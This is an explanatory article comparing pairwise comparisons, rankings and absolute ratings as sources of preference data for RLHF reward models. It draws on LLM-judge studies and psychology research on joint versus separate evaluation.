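# How pairwise comparisons distort preference judgments, compared with absolute ratings

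## Pairwise choice, ranking and absolute rating, and how each becomes a reward

A preference judgment is an assessment of how good something is, or of which of several things is better. Psychologists have collected such judgments for about a century, and AI developers now collect them in bulk to teach models what a good answer looks like. The judge, who may be a person or another language model (an "LLM judge"), can pick the better of two answers (pairwise choice), put several in order (ranking), or score one answer on its own (absolute rating). The same judge often gives conflicting judgments across these formats, and the conflicts carry over into whatever the developer trains on those judgments.

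### The same three answers, judged three ways

Suppose someone asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and gets three short replies. Answer A is "About ten minutes." Answer B is "About ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it in cold water so the yolk doesn't go green at the edge." Answer C is "Four minutes, guaranteed. Works every time!" A is right, and B is right and adds a useful tip. C is worded very confidently but is wrong, because four minutes leaves the yolk runny.

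In an absolute rating, also called pointwise scoring, the judge sees each answer alone and scores it, giving, say, A 5 out of 7, B 6 and C 2. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and says which is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. Three answers make three pairs, and a judge whose choices match those ratings picks B over A, B over C and A over C. In a listwise ranking, the judge sees all three together and returns the order B, A, C. Psychologists use the term "joint evaluation" for judging options side by side and "separate evaluation" for judging each one alone. Comparisons and rankings give ordinal data, which record only which answers are better than others. Ratings give cardinal data, which are supposed to also record how much better they are.

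For an LLM judge, the difference between pairwise choice and absolute rating can be a few lines of the prompt. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote one prompt that shows an instruction with two responses and asks for "A", "B" or "C" (a tie), and another that shows a single response and asks for a score from 1 to 7. They ran each pair in both orders and combined the results. For the ratings, they averaged the seven scores, weighting each by the probability the judge model gave it, so a rating could fall between whole numbers. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for models that score answers, includes a listwise version in which the judge ranks four shuffled answers and first place gets 4 points, second 3, third 2 and last 1. That conversion makes every step in the ranking the same size, although the judge gave only an order. In the egg example, it would put A as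 far from B as from C.

A judgment on a numbered scale can still be a pairwise comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a five-step scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The labeler enters a single integer, as in an absolute rating, but it describes how A compares with B. Scales with an even number of steps have no tie option, so the labeler must choose one.

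### Why reinforcement learning from human feedback began with comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers first collect human judgments of answers from a language model that can already follow instructions. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score that fits those judgments. Finally, they have the language model generate many answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. People judge only a small fraction of the language model's answers, and the reward model scores the rest in their place.

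Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea up to modern neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers dropped the pairs marked impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

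Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they had noticed, while working with raters, that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In their experiment on the question, they replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and trained one reward model on the program's comparisons and another on its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, while neither method won consistently on the Atari games. Since the program never errs, this result cannot show that people compare better than they score. Christiano and colleagues attributed the advantage on the robots to reward sizes that varied a great deal between clips, which makes exact scores hard to fit, and which comparisons smooth out. (They had already reduced the Atari rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign.) *When is it Better to Compare than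 to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) had given some earlier support to the claim about people, finding that comparing was typically faster and less noisy than scoring in tasks for online crowd workers.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to a general-purpose assistant, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, one of roughly 40 contractors scored four to nine answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and then ranked them all, rather than judging pairs. The researchers said they used rankings for speed, and they split each ranking of K answers into all K(K−1)/2 pairs it implies, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

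Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each answer appears in K−1 of them, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in one training step. Pairs taken from a ranking also cannot form a circle, in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, even if the labeler would have produced one by judging each pair separately. A data set of "comparisons" may therefore include judgments that nobody made by looking at two answers alone.

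### From verdicts to scores

A reward model has to output a number for a single answer, while a comparison is a fact about two. The bridge between them is older than computing. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a hidden quality score, that a judge perceives the score with some random error, and that the judge picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, then

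$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the hidden scores, $\sigma$ is the spread of the error in the difference, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance each way.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative in 1952, and nearly all of RLHF rests on it. They put the logistic curve in place of the normal one:

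$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose B's hidden score is 2 and A's is 1. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73, so B should win 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. The win rate for a given gap also depends on the formula. Under Thurstone's, with $\sigma$ set to 1, a gap of 1 gives 84% instead of 73%.

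To fit the scores, developers minimise the log-loss. For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$ it is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model already scores the winner 1 point above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the loser winning, so the least expected results move the scores most.

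The 73% in the example is how often one labeler picks the better answer, not how often two labelers agree, which Ouyang and colleagues also put at about 73% for the people who labeled their training data. Two labelers who each independently pick the better answer 73% of the time agree on only 61% of pairs. To agree on 73%, each would have to pick the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a hidden gap of roughly 1.6 if all pairs were equally close.

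If the formula gives B a 73% chance of being preferred to A, the remaining 27% has at least two possible explanations. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every answer has one fixed true value. Each labeler adds a personal bias to each answer and then chooses without any randomness, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across labelers. Under these assumptions, 73 labelers in 100 prefer B and the other 27 prefer A. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if the randomness is in each labeler's choice, so that one labeler would pick B 73 times out of 100. A data set with one judgment per pair cannot show whether labelers consistently disagree with each other or individual labelers vary from one choice to the next.

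Both readings assume that an answer's score does not depend on the answer shown beside it, which is the assumption that matters most for studying comparison effects. Shah and colleagues argue from their experiments that people do not compare two things by first scoring each and then checking which score is higher. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair, but it cannot represent an effect of the pairing itself. If B wins only because it looks fuller next to A, the fitted model gives B a higher score in every other comparison too.

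For full rankings there is an extension called the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to $e^{r}$:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the score of the answer in place $k$. If B, A and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, B comes first with probability 0.67 and A then beats C with probability 0.73, so the order B, A, C has probability 0.49. With only two answers, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry.

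Ratings need less machinery. If a judge gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $s$, the developer can train the reward model to predict that score and penalise the squared error:

$$L = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

With squared error, a prediction of 4.2 for an answer that the judge scored 5 gives a loss of 0.64. Squared error is the natural choice if a rating equals true quality plus normally distributed noise, which is how Shah and colleagues model it. It keeps the zero point and the unit of the judge's scale, so a 6 on one prompt and a 2 on another stay four points apart. It also uses the ratings without correction, so a labeler who never gives more than 5 pulls scores down, and the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 6 to 7.

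Sun and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry is not necessary, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and an ordinary classifier that predicts wins and losses can do that too. This holds for best-of-n, where a developer generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It holds less well for reinforcement learning, which raises the average score over many answers, so stretching some gaps between scores and shrinking others can change which behaviour has the highest average score.

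Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes use Bradley–Terry in its original setting, with few players and many games. On one such leaderboard, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. In reward modeling, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate its score. The reward model instead learns, across many answers, which properties of a text tend to go with winning. Labelers' random errors largely average out, but a consistent preference for, say, confident wording does not, because the model learns it as one of those properties.

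### What developers collect in 2025 and 2026

Current practice is only partly public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. The most common technique he describes is a graded comparison, in which the labeler says which answer is better and how strongly they prefer it. Developers usually discard the strength and train only on which answer the labeler preferred. Meta used the strength as a margin in the loss for Llama 2, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

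Many of the judges are now language models. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Lambert recommends that newcomers to the field try AI feedback first, and describes it as low in noise but high in bias, whereas human data are high in noise but low in bias. The difference matters for comparisons because averaging many of them reduces noise but not bias.

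NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a large language model to reason about two answers and then predict three labels: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer, and a preference score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). In the RLHF stage, the model being trained writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a ring and compares each only with its two neighbours. This takes 16 comparisons and places each answer once in each position. An answer's basic reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from its two comparisons.

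The preference score enters that reward only to break ties. If both answers get the same helpfulness score, the reward adds the distance between the preference score and 3.5, the middle of the scale, to the better answer's score and subtracts it from the other's. A tie can therefore produce a wider gap in reward than a one-point difference in helpfulness. Two answers that both score 4, with a preference score of 2, end up at 5.5 and 2.5, while two answers that score 5 and 4 stay one point apart. The judge model sees both answers when it assigns the helpfulness scores, so they are not quite absolute ratings. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from the same company, keeps this kind of judge but goes back to comparing all pairs.

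The other trend runs towards judging answers singly. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, each with a weight. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports with the help of search tools, defines its reward this way. In the simplest form a judge checks each criterion against one answer and the reward is

$$R = \sum_{k} w_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the weight. A rubric for the egg question might give 5 points for a time of nine minutes or more and 1 point for advice on cooling, and take 1 point off for a guarantee with no grounds. B then scores 6, A scores 5 and C scores −1. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete items leave less room for the judge's biases. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the model that does the checking.

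Rubrics have spread quickly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds partly documented, rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4, for example, pairs rubric-guided data with a judge model for tasks where no program can check the answer. A developer in 2026 can therefore choose between comparisons and rubrics.

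### What counts as a distortion

Suppose a judge gives responses A and B 5 points each on a seven-point scale when it sees them separately, but picks B when it sees them together. The disagreement doesn't show which format went wrong. The scale may have been too coarse to register a useful tip in B, in which case the comparison caught a real difference. Or B may have won because it was longer. Many studies of feedback formats report how often ratings and comparisons conflict, but that rate alone is only evidence of a problem somewhere.

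A distortion is a change in a verdict that comes from something irrelevant to the stated criterion. Tripathi and colleagues give a version precise enough to test. Let $p$ be the criterion, $y$ an answer to prompt $x$, and $y_f$ the same answer with an extra feature $f$, such as a more assertive tone, that leaves its quality under $p$ unchanged. The judge's evaluation $R$ is distorted if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad \text{while} \quad p(y) = p(y_f)$$

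To apply the definition, a researcher needs either a known right answer or a change that should not matter. Tripathi and colleagues use both. In one data set, the better response is the one that follows formatting instructions, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, which a program can check. The other contains ordinary conversations, where there is no sure way to tell which answer is better, so they record the judge's first choice, rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and ask the judge again. This second method assumes that the rewriting doesn't improve the answer. But a longer version may also explain more, and then the judge could be right to change its choice.

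Swapping the order of two answers is a cleaner test because their text stays the same. If the winner changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, or the answers are so close that neither verdict means much. A judge can pass the test and still be wrong, as when it compares answers about eggs and picks C over A in both orders because C sounds sure of itself.

A comparison can distort a judgment only if there is a criterion to judge by. If the question is "which do you like more?", a taste for confident answers is the preference, not an error. Developers often leave the criterion loose, with words like "helpful" or "better", and part of the disagreement over whether comparisons mislead is about what the judge was supposed to assess.

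Comparison can distort a judgment in three ways, which call for different remedies. Some errors can arise only when options are compared. The rating of an answer shown alone cannot depend on display order, and ratings of three answers on one scale cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A developer can measure such errors without knowing the right answer, and can cancel some of them by asking for the same comparison again with the order reversed.

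Other errors occur in both formats but grow when two answers are compared side by side. A judge who rates C alone may well be misled by its certainty. When C appears next to the plain "About ten minutes", that certainty is also one of the few visible differences between the two answers, so a judge who has to choose may give it more weight. A fair test measures the error under both formats, because an error found in comparisons doesn't count against them if ratings have just as much of it.

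Comparisons also lose information even when the judge makes no mistake. The form doesn't record how much better the winner is or whether it is any good, so using more careful judges or reversing the order of the answers cannot recover that information. If C beats a fourth answer that recommends thirty seconds, the data set records that win in the same form as B's win over C.

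## How often the same judge disagrees with itself across formats

Researchers can check how much the format matters by collecting ratings and comparisons on the same pairs of answers and counting the conflicts. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, published the first large count for language-model feedback. Ratings and comparisons conflicted on about 60% of pairs, whether the judges were people or OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In most of these conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, rather than the two producing opposite verdicts. The human ratings and comparisons also came from different people, so the human figure doesn't measure how often individuals disagree with themselves.

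### What the 60% contains

Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs of answers to the same instruction, which gave 42,000 pairs with both kinds of judgment. Crowd workers supplied both kinds for 500 pairs, and the researchers combined three workers' judgments on each item. To compare the formats, they turned the ratings into verdicts. If A scored 5 and B scored 4, the ratings favoured A, and if both scored 5, the ratings counted as a tie. Regrouping their counts gives these shares of all pairs:

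| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Winner in the comparison, tie in the ratings | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparison, winner in the ratings | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The last three rows add up to about 59% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction has these totals the wrong way round.)

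Only 14.2% of the human comparisons are strict reversals. Another 45% are a tie in one format and a win in the other, which hardly counts as a contradiction. Ratings on a seven-point scale often tie, especially if the scores bunch together, and GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6. The comparison form discouraged people from choosing ties, because the tie button included the words "Use Sparingly". GPT-3.5 had no tie button, so Bansal and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the winner changed. Its tied comparisons, 47% of the total, are therefore pairs where the order of the answers decided the verdict.

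When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of the pairs judged by humans and 38% of those judged by GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Overall agreement, including ties, was also weak. The two formats agreed on 41% of the pairs judged by humans and 42% of those judged by GPT-3.5, while unrelated verdicts with the same shares of wins and ties would agree on 33% and 38%.

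Conflicts were more common on close pairs. When people rated one answer higher, the average gap between the two ratings was 1.58 points if the comparison favoured the same answer and 1.28 if it favoured the other. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the judge, ratings and comparisons conflicted on 50% of pairs. Both models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current judges.

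Bansal and colleagues also don't establish which qualities each format leads people to favor. In their abstract, they write that for one particular pair, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. Their worked example shows the opposite. Workers judged two fill-in-the-blank questions that were supposed to be 15 to 30 words long and built around the word "peeling". Both broke the rules. Two of the three workers who compared them chose the longer one, and one of those two explained that it read like a riddle while the other was boring. The workers who rated them gave the longer one 2 and the shorter one 4, and listed the rules that the longer one broke. The ratings followed the stated task more closely in this case, but one pair can't establish a general pattern. Across the human comparisons, preferred and rejected answers had the same average length.

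### The missing repeat baseline

To blame the format for a conflict, one needs to know how often the judge would change its verdict if it answered the same question twice in the same format. Suppose a judge favours B over A with probability $p$, whichever format it uses. Two independent verdicts then conflict with probability

$$P(\text{conflict}) = 2p(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 0.8, this is 0.32, so the two formats would give opposite verdicts on about a third of such pairs even if the format had no effect.

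Bansal and colleagues don't report this baseline. They also had thirteen workers do the ratings and another thirteen do the comparisons, so the 59% includes ordinary disagreement between people, which was large. Within the comparison format, a fourth worker's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. The same scoring rule gives 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2) for the table above, so by this measure people disagreed across formats about as much as they did within one.

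The table could still mask some effect of the format, because it compares the combined verdict of three workers with that of three others, and two combined verdicts should agree more often than a combined verdict and a single worker's choice. But the human figure isn't evidence that people contradict themselves 60% of the time.

The GPT-3.5 figure does describe a single judge, and random variation is a less likely explanation for it. Bansal and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, and the rate of conflict hardly changed when they tried higher temperatures. A steady rate doesn't show how often the model would disagree with itself if it repeated the same task, though, because different pairs could be in conflict each time.

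*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured such a baseline for two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, in random order, and scored each answer alone 50 times from 1 to 10. The share of a judge's comparisons that went against its own majority verdict (the flip rate) averaged 13.6%. Two single runs conflict more often than that, because either one can go against the majority. On a pair with a 14% flip rate and no ties, they would conflict 24% of the time. Flip rates varied widely across tasks, with no flips on about 30% of them and rates above 20% on another 28%.

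At temperature 0, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If GPT-3.5 was anywhere near as consistent, randomness explains little of its 58%. The remaining explanations would be the coarse rating scale, the order of the answers, and perhaps a real change in the criteria that affect the model's judgment when two answers are presented together.

Yagubyan also compared the choices with the scores. The two answers' average scores differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both judges usually picked a winner. The data don't support Yagubyan's conclusion that comparison amplifies differences that do not exist. A single score had a margin of error of 1.2 points, so a 9 against an 8 means little. But averaging 50 scores for each answer cuts the margin on the gap to roughly 0.24 points, so many gaps of around 0.36 could be real. The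 paper's significance test checks whether one set of answers scored higher across all 29 tasks, so a lead for A on one task cancels a lead for B on another. Both sets of answers also averaged above 9 out of 10, which left the judges little room to separate them.

The study is small, with 29 tasks and two judges from one company, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair and was also one of the judges. The study is most useful as a baseline for repeated comparisons, because it measures the size of the score gaps but not how often the answer with the lower average score won.

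### People who judged the same pairs more than once

People are not clearly more consistent than these models. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual choice about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard. That rate is close to Yagubyan's flip rate, and implies that a participant's choices in two sessions would conflict on at most 18–30% of those pairs.

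For AI answers, the nearest equivalent is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users. Ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of answers to their own questions again, and they favoured the same answer as before in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers had picked these pairs because the answers differed substantially, so agreement might be lower for closer pairs.

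In Bansal and colleagues' human data, when the comparison had a winner, the ratings favoured the same answer only 40% of the time. The gap between 68% and 40% is too large to be chance, but the format can't explain all of it, because the second figure involves different people, different answers and a rating scale that often produces ties. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) raises a related problem for AI judges. People are inconsistent too, so a designer needs to run the same test on people and models to find out whether a model's preferences shift more with the form of the question.

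Translation research comes closer to a proper test, because the same people worked in every format. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators judge each translation in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The researchers converted the marked errors into scores. Scores from translations marked one at a time conflicted with the direct choices on 45% of pairs.

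Here the pattern of ties was reversed, with separate scores tying on only 7% of pairs and direct choices on 16–19%. Separate scores rarely tied because each was a total of errors of different severity, and two such totals are seldom equal. The rate of conflict between formats therefore depends partly on how fine the rating scale is, and is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Song and colleagues also selected translation systems of similar quality, which makes conflicts more likely. The translators did the separate scoring in 2023 and the side-by-side comparisons in 2024, so their standards may have changed in between.

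Much of this conflict disappeared when Song and colleagues averaged the judgments to rank whole translation systems. All three methods agreed on the better system in nine of ten pairs, and in the tenth the direct choices reversed the order by a margin that could be chance. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better may lose little by using either format, though in Bansal and colleagues' tests the format did affect which trained system looked better. The conflict affects a reward model more, because it learns from the individual judgments.

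In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected nearly all the data needed for a full test. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs. Each specialist also saw 30 pairs a second time, with as few as ten other pairs in between, and gave the same verdict on 78–93% of them. All five specialists in a genre agreed on 42% of the direct comparisons, and on 29% of the same pairs when the researchers derived the verdicts from ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people also agreed with one another more when comparing captions than when rating them.

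Those figures set one person against another, however. The missing number is how often a specialist's own ratings conflict with that specialist's own comparisons, and Zhao and colleagues plan to release the raw judgments that would supply it. (They also describe Bansal and colleagues' ratings and comparisons as coming from the same annotators, which is an easy mistake to make with that study.)

A judge who switches from rating answers to comparing them sees a second answer and also gives a choice instead of a number. To test the effect of seeing the second answer alone, Bansal and colleagues collected 1–7 scores with both answers in view. These scores conflicted with separate scores on the same scale for 58% of 500 pairs, as often as the choices did. In Song and colleagues' data, marking errors on single translations and marking them side by side gave the same verdict on about 63% of pairs.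 Side-by-side error marking and a direct choice between the two translations also agreed on about 63%.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, instead kept both answers in view throughout. Labelers scored each answer from 0 to 4, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The preferences followed the differences in helpfulness scores closely, with a correlation of 0.90, though 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores still had a consistent favourite. The correlation probably overstates how well the formats agree, because a labeler who has just written down a 4 and a 3 has a reason to prefer the first answer, and because the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair. Even so, the three studies suggest that seeing the other answer matters at least as much as giving a choice instead of a number. None of them had the same judges repeat both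 formats, so an unknown share of the disagreement between formats is ordinary inconsistency.

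## Why seeing two options side by side changes what people weigh

Bazerman, Loewenstein and White showed in 1992 that people can reverse a preference once they see the alternative. They asked participants to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over the money from a vacant lot. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. As Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues recount in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), 75% of participants found the unequal settlement more acceptable when they compared the two. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

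In earlier experiments, as in most studies of AI answers, the kind of response changed along with the number of options shown. Later experiments asked for the same response, usually a price, whether people saw one option or two, so any reversal must come from seeing the other option.

### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. On average, students who saw both offered about $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one, while those who saw only one offered about $20 for the larger or $24 for the smaller. The $4 gap between the groups who saw only one dictionary could be chance, but the change in relative offers between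 seeing one and seeing both is too large for that.

Hsee argues that the students knew a torn cover was bad but didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary. Those who saw only one dictionary had little besides the cover to judge it by, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries. Hsee calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a value is without a comparison. The evaluability hypothesis holds that such attributes count for more in joint than in separate evaluation, while attributes that are easy to judge alone count for less.

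A second experiment, with 112 students, tested which attribute was hard to judge. The students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. Hsee also asked the students who saw only one candidate to rate, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience.

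The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Hsee made a hard-to-judge attribute easier to judge. He asked 202 students to price two CD changers, one with room for 5 discs and 0.003% distortion, the other with room for 20 discs and 0.01% distortion. All knew that less distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that distortion in most models on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

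| Condition | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, seen separately | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, seen separately | $222 | $177 |

The students reversed their preference only when they were not given the range. One sentence about the market gave them a reference point, as a second product would have. Comparison is therefore only one way to give a judge a reference point, and a rater who already has one should not need a comparison.

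Hsee and colleagues showed that people rate the same score differently depending on what they know about other scores. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score of 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar exam. Among students who knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for the lowest score to 5.8 for the highest. Students who knew that the average score was 1,250 gave average ratings of about 4.6 for both lower scores and 6.6 for both higher ones. Students who knew the best and worst possible scores distinguished between all four, with average ratings rising from 3.0 to 8.3.

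If the hypothesis carries over to AI answers, ratings and comparisons should conflict less when the raters know the subject. For example, an answer might say to boil an egg for four minutes to get a firm yolk. A cook can mark it down without seeing another answer. Someone who has never boiled an egg may give it a middling score, and notice the problem only when another answer recommends ten minutes.

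### Errors in separate evaluation

A buyer might reasonably care about either the cover or the entries, so the dictionary experiment doesn't show which group was right. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) removed the trade-off by making one option plainly better. One ice-cream vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7 ounces. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7 ounces.

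Hsee found the same pattern with dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces. People who saw only one set offered $23.25 for the larger set and $32.69 for the smaller one, while those who saw both offered $32.03 for the larger and $29.70 for the smaller.

People who see only one option still compare it with something: the ice cream with its cup, the intact pieces with the full set, or a gift with other gifts of its kind. In another of Hsee's experiments, one group of students rated the generosity of a friend who gave a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. Another group rated a friend who gave a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The scarf giver's average rating was 5.63 and the coat giver's was 5.00, on a scale from 0 to 6.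 The groups judged the gifts against different price ranges, so the two averages don't measure the same thing. Hsee points out that nobody in these experiments knowingly preferred less, since only the experimenter could see both options.

People who judge options separately can also miss very large differences in quantity. Hsee and colleagues cite a survey in which three groups said what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. One group offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, another $78 to save 20,000, and the third $88 to save 200,000.

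In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia (2018) propose another explanation for results like the dinnerware one, which is that people average the parts of a bundle when they see it alone but add them when they compare it with another bundle. Suppose a CV lists one job worth 9 points and another worth 6. An employer who sees only this CV averages the jobs to 7.5, so the weaker job lowers the candidate's score from 9. An employer who compares it with a CV listing only the 9-point job adds them to 15, so the weaker job helps.

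Weaver and Garcia studied law professors judging candidates for faculty posts. Adding middle-tier publications to a higher-tier one lowered a candidate's evaluation when the professors judged the candidate alone, but raised it when they judged two candidates side by side. Expertise did not remove the effect, although the evaluability hypothesis suggests it should help. In another of their four studies, each further piece of mildly favourable information raised joint evaluations and lowered separate evaluations by a roughly constant amount.

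Whether adding or averaging is the error depends on the goal. A law school that wants more research should add up the publications. But someone who asks how long to boil an egg may get nothing from three extra, mildly interesting remarks about eggs. If labelers behave like the professors, those remarks will lower an answer's rating when it is judged alone but improve its chances in a comparison.

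### When comparison makes small differences look large

Joint evaluation has its own characteristic error. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Others considered only one of the figures.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures compared | Happiness, one figure seen alone |
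|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

The students who saw one figure were happy if the book had sold at all, and the number of copies hardly mattered to them. The students who compared figures expected to be much happier with 240 copies than with 80. This is an example of what Hsee and Zhang call distinction bias, in which people who compare options overestimate how much a difference of degree will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. They don't expect the bias for differences in kind, such as the difference between no sales and some. In this study, comparison even reduced that difference, from 5.0 points to 1.7.

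The scores in the table may partly reflect how people use a scale. A student who circles 7 for 80 copies doesn't know that the same scale also has to cover 240, while a student who sees all four figures has a reason to spread them over the nine points. Similar scores from separate groups don't prove that the groups would feel the same.

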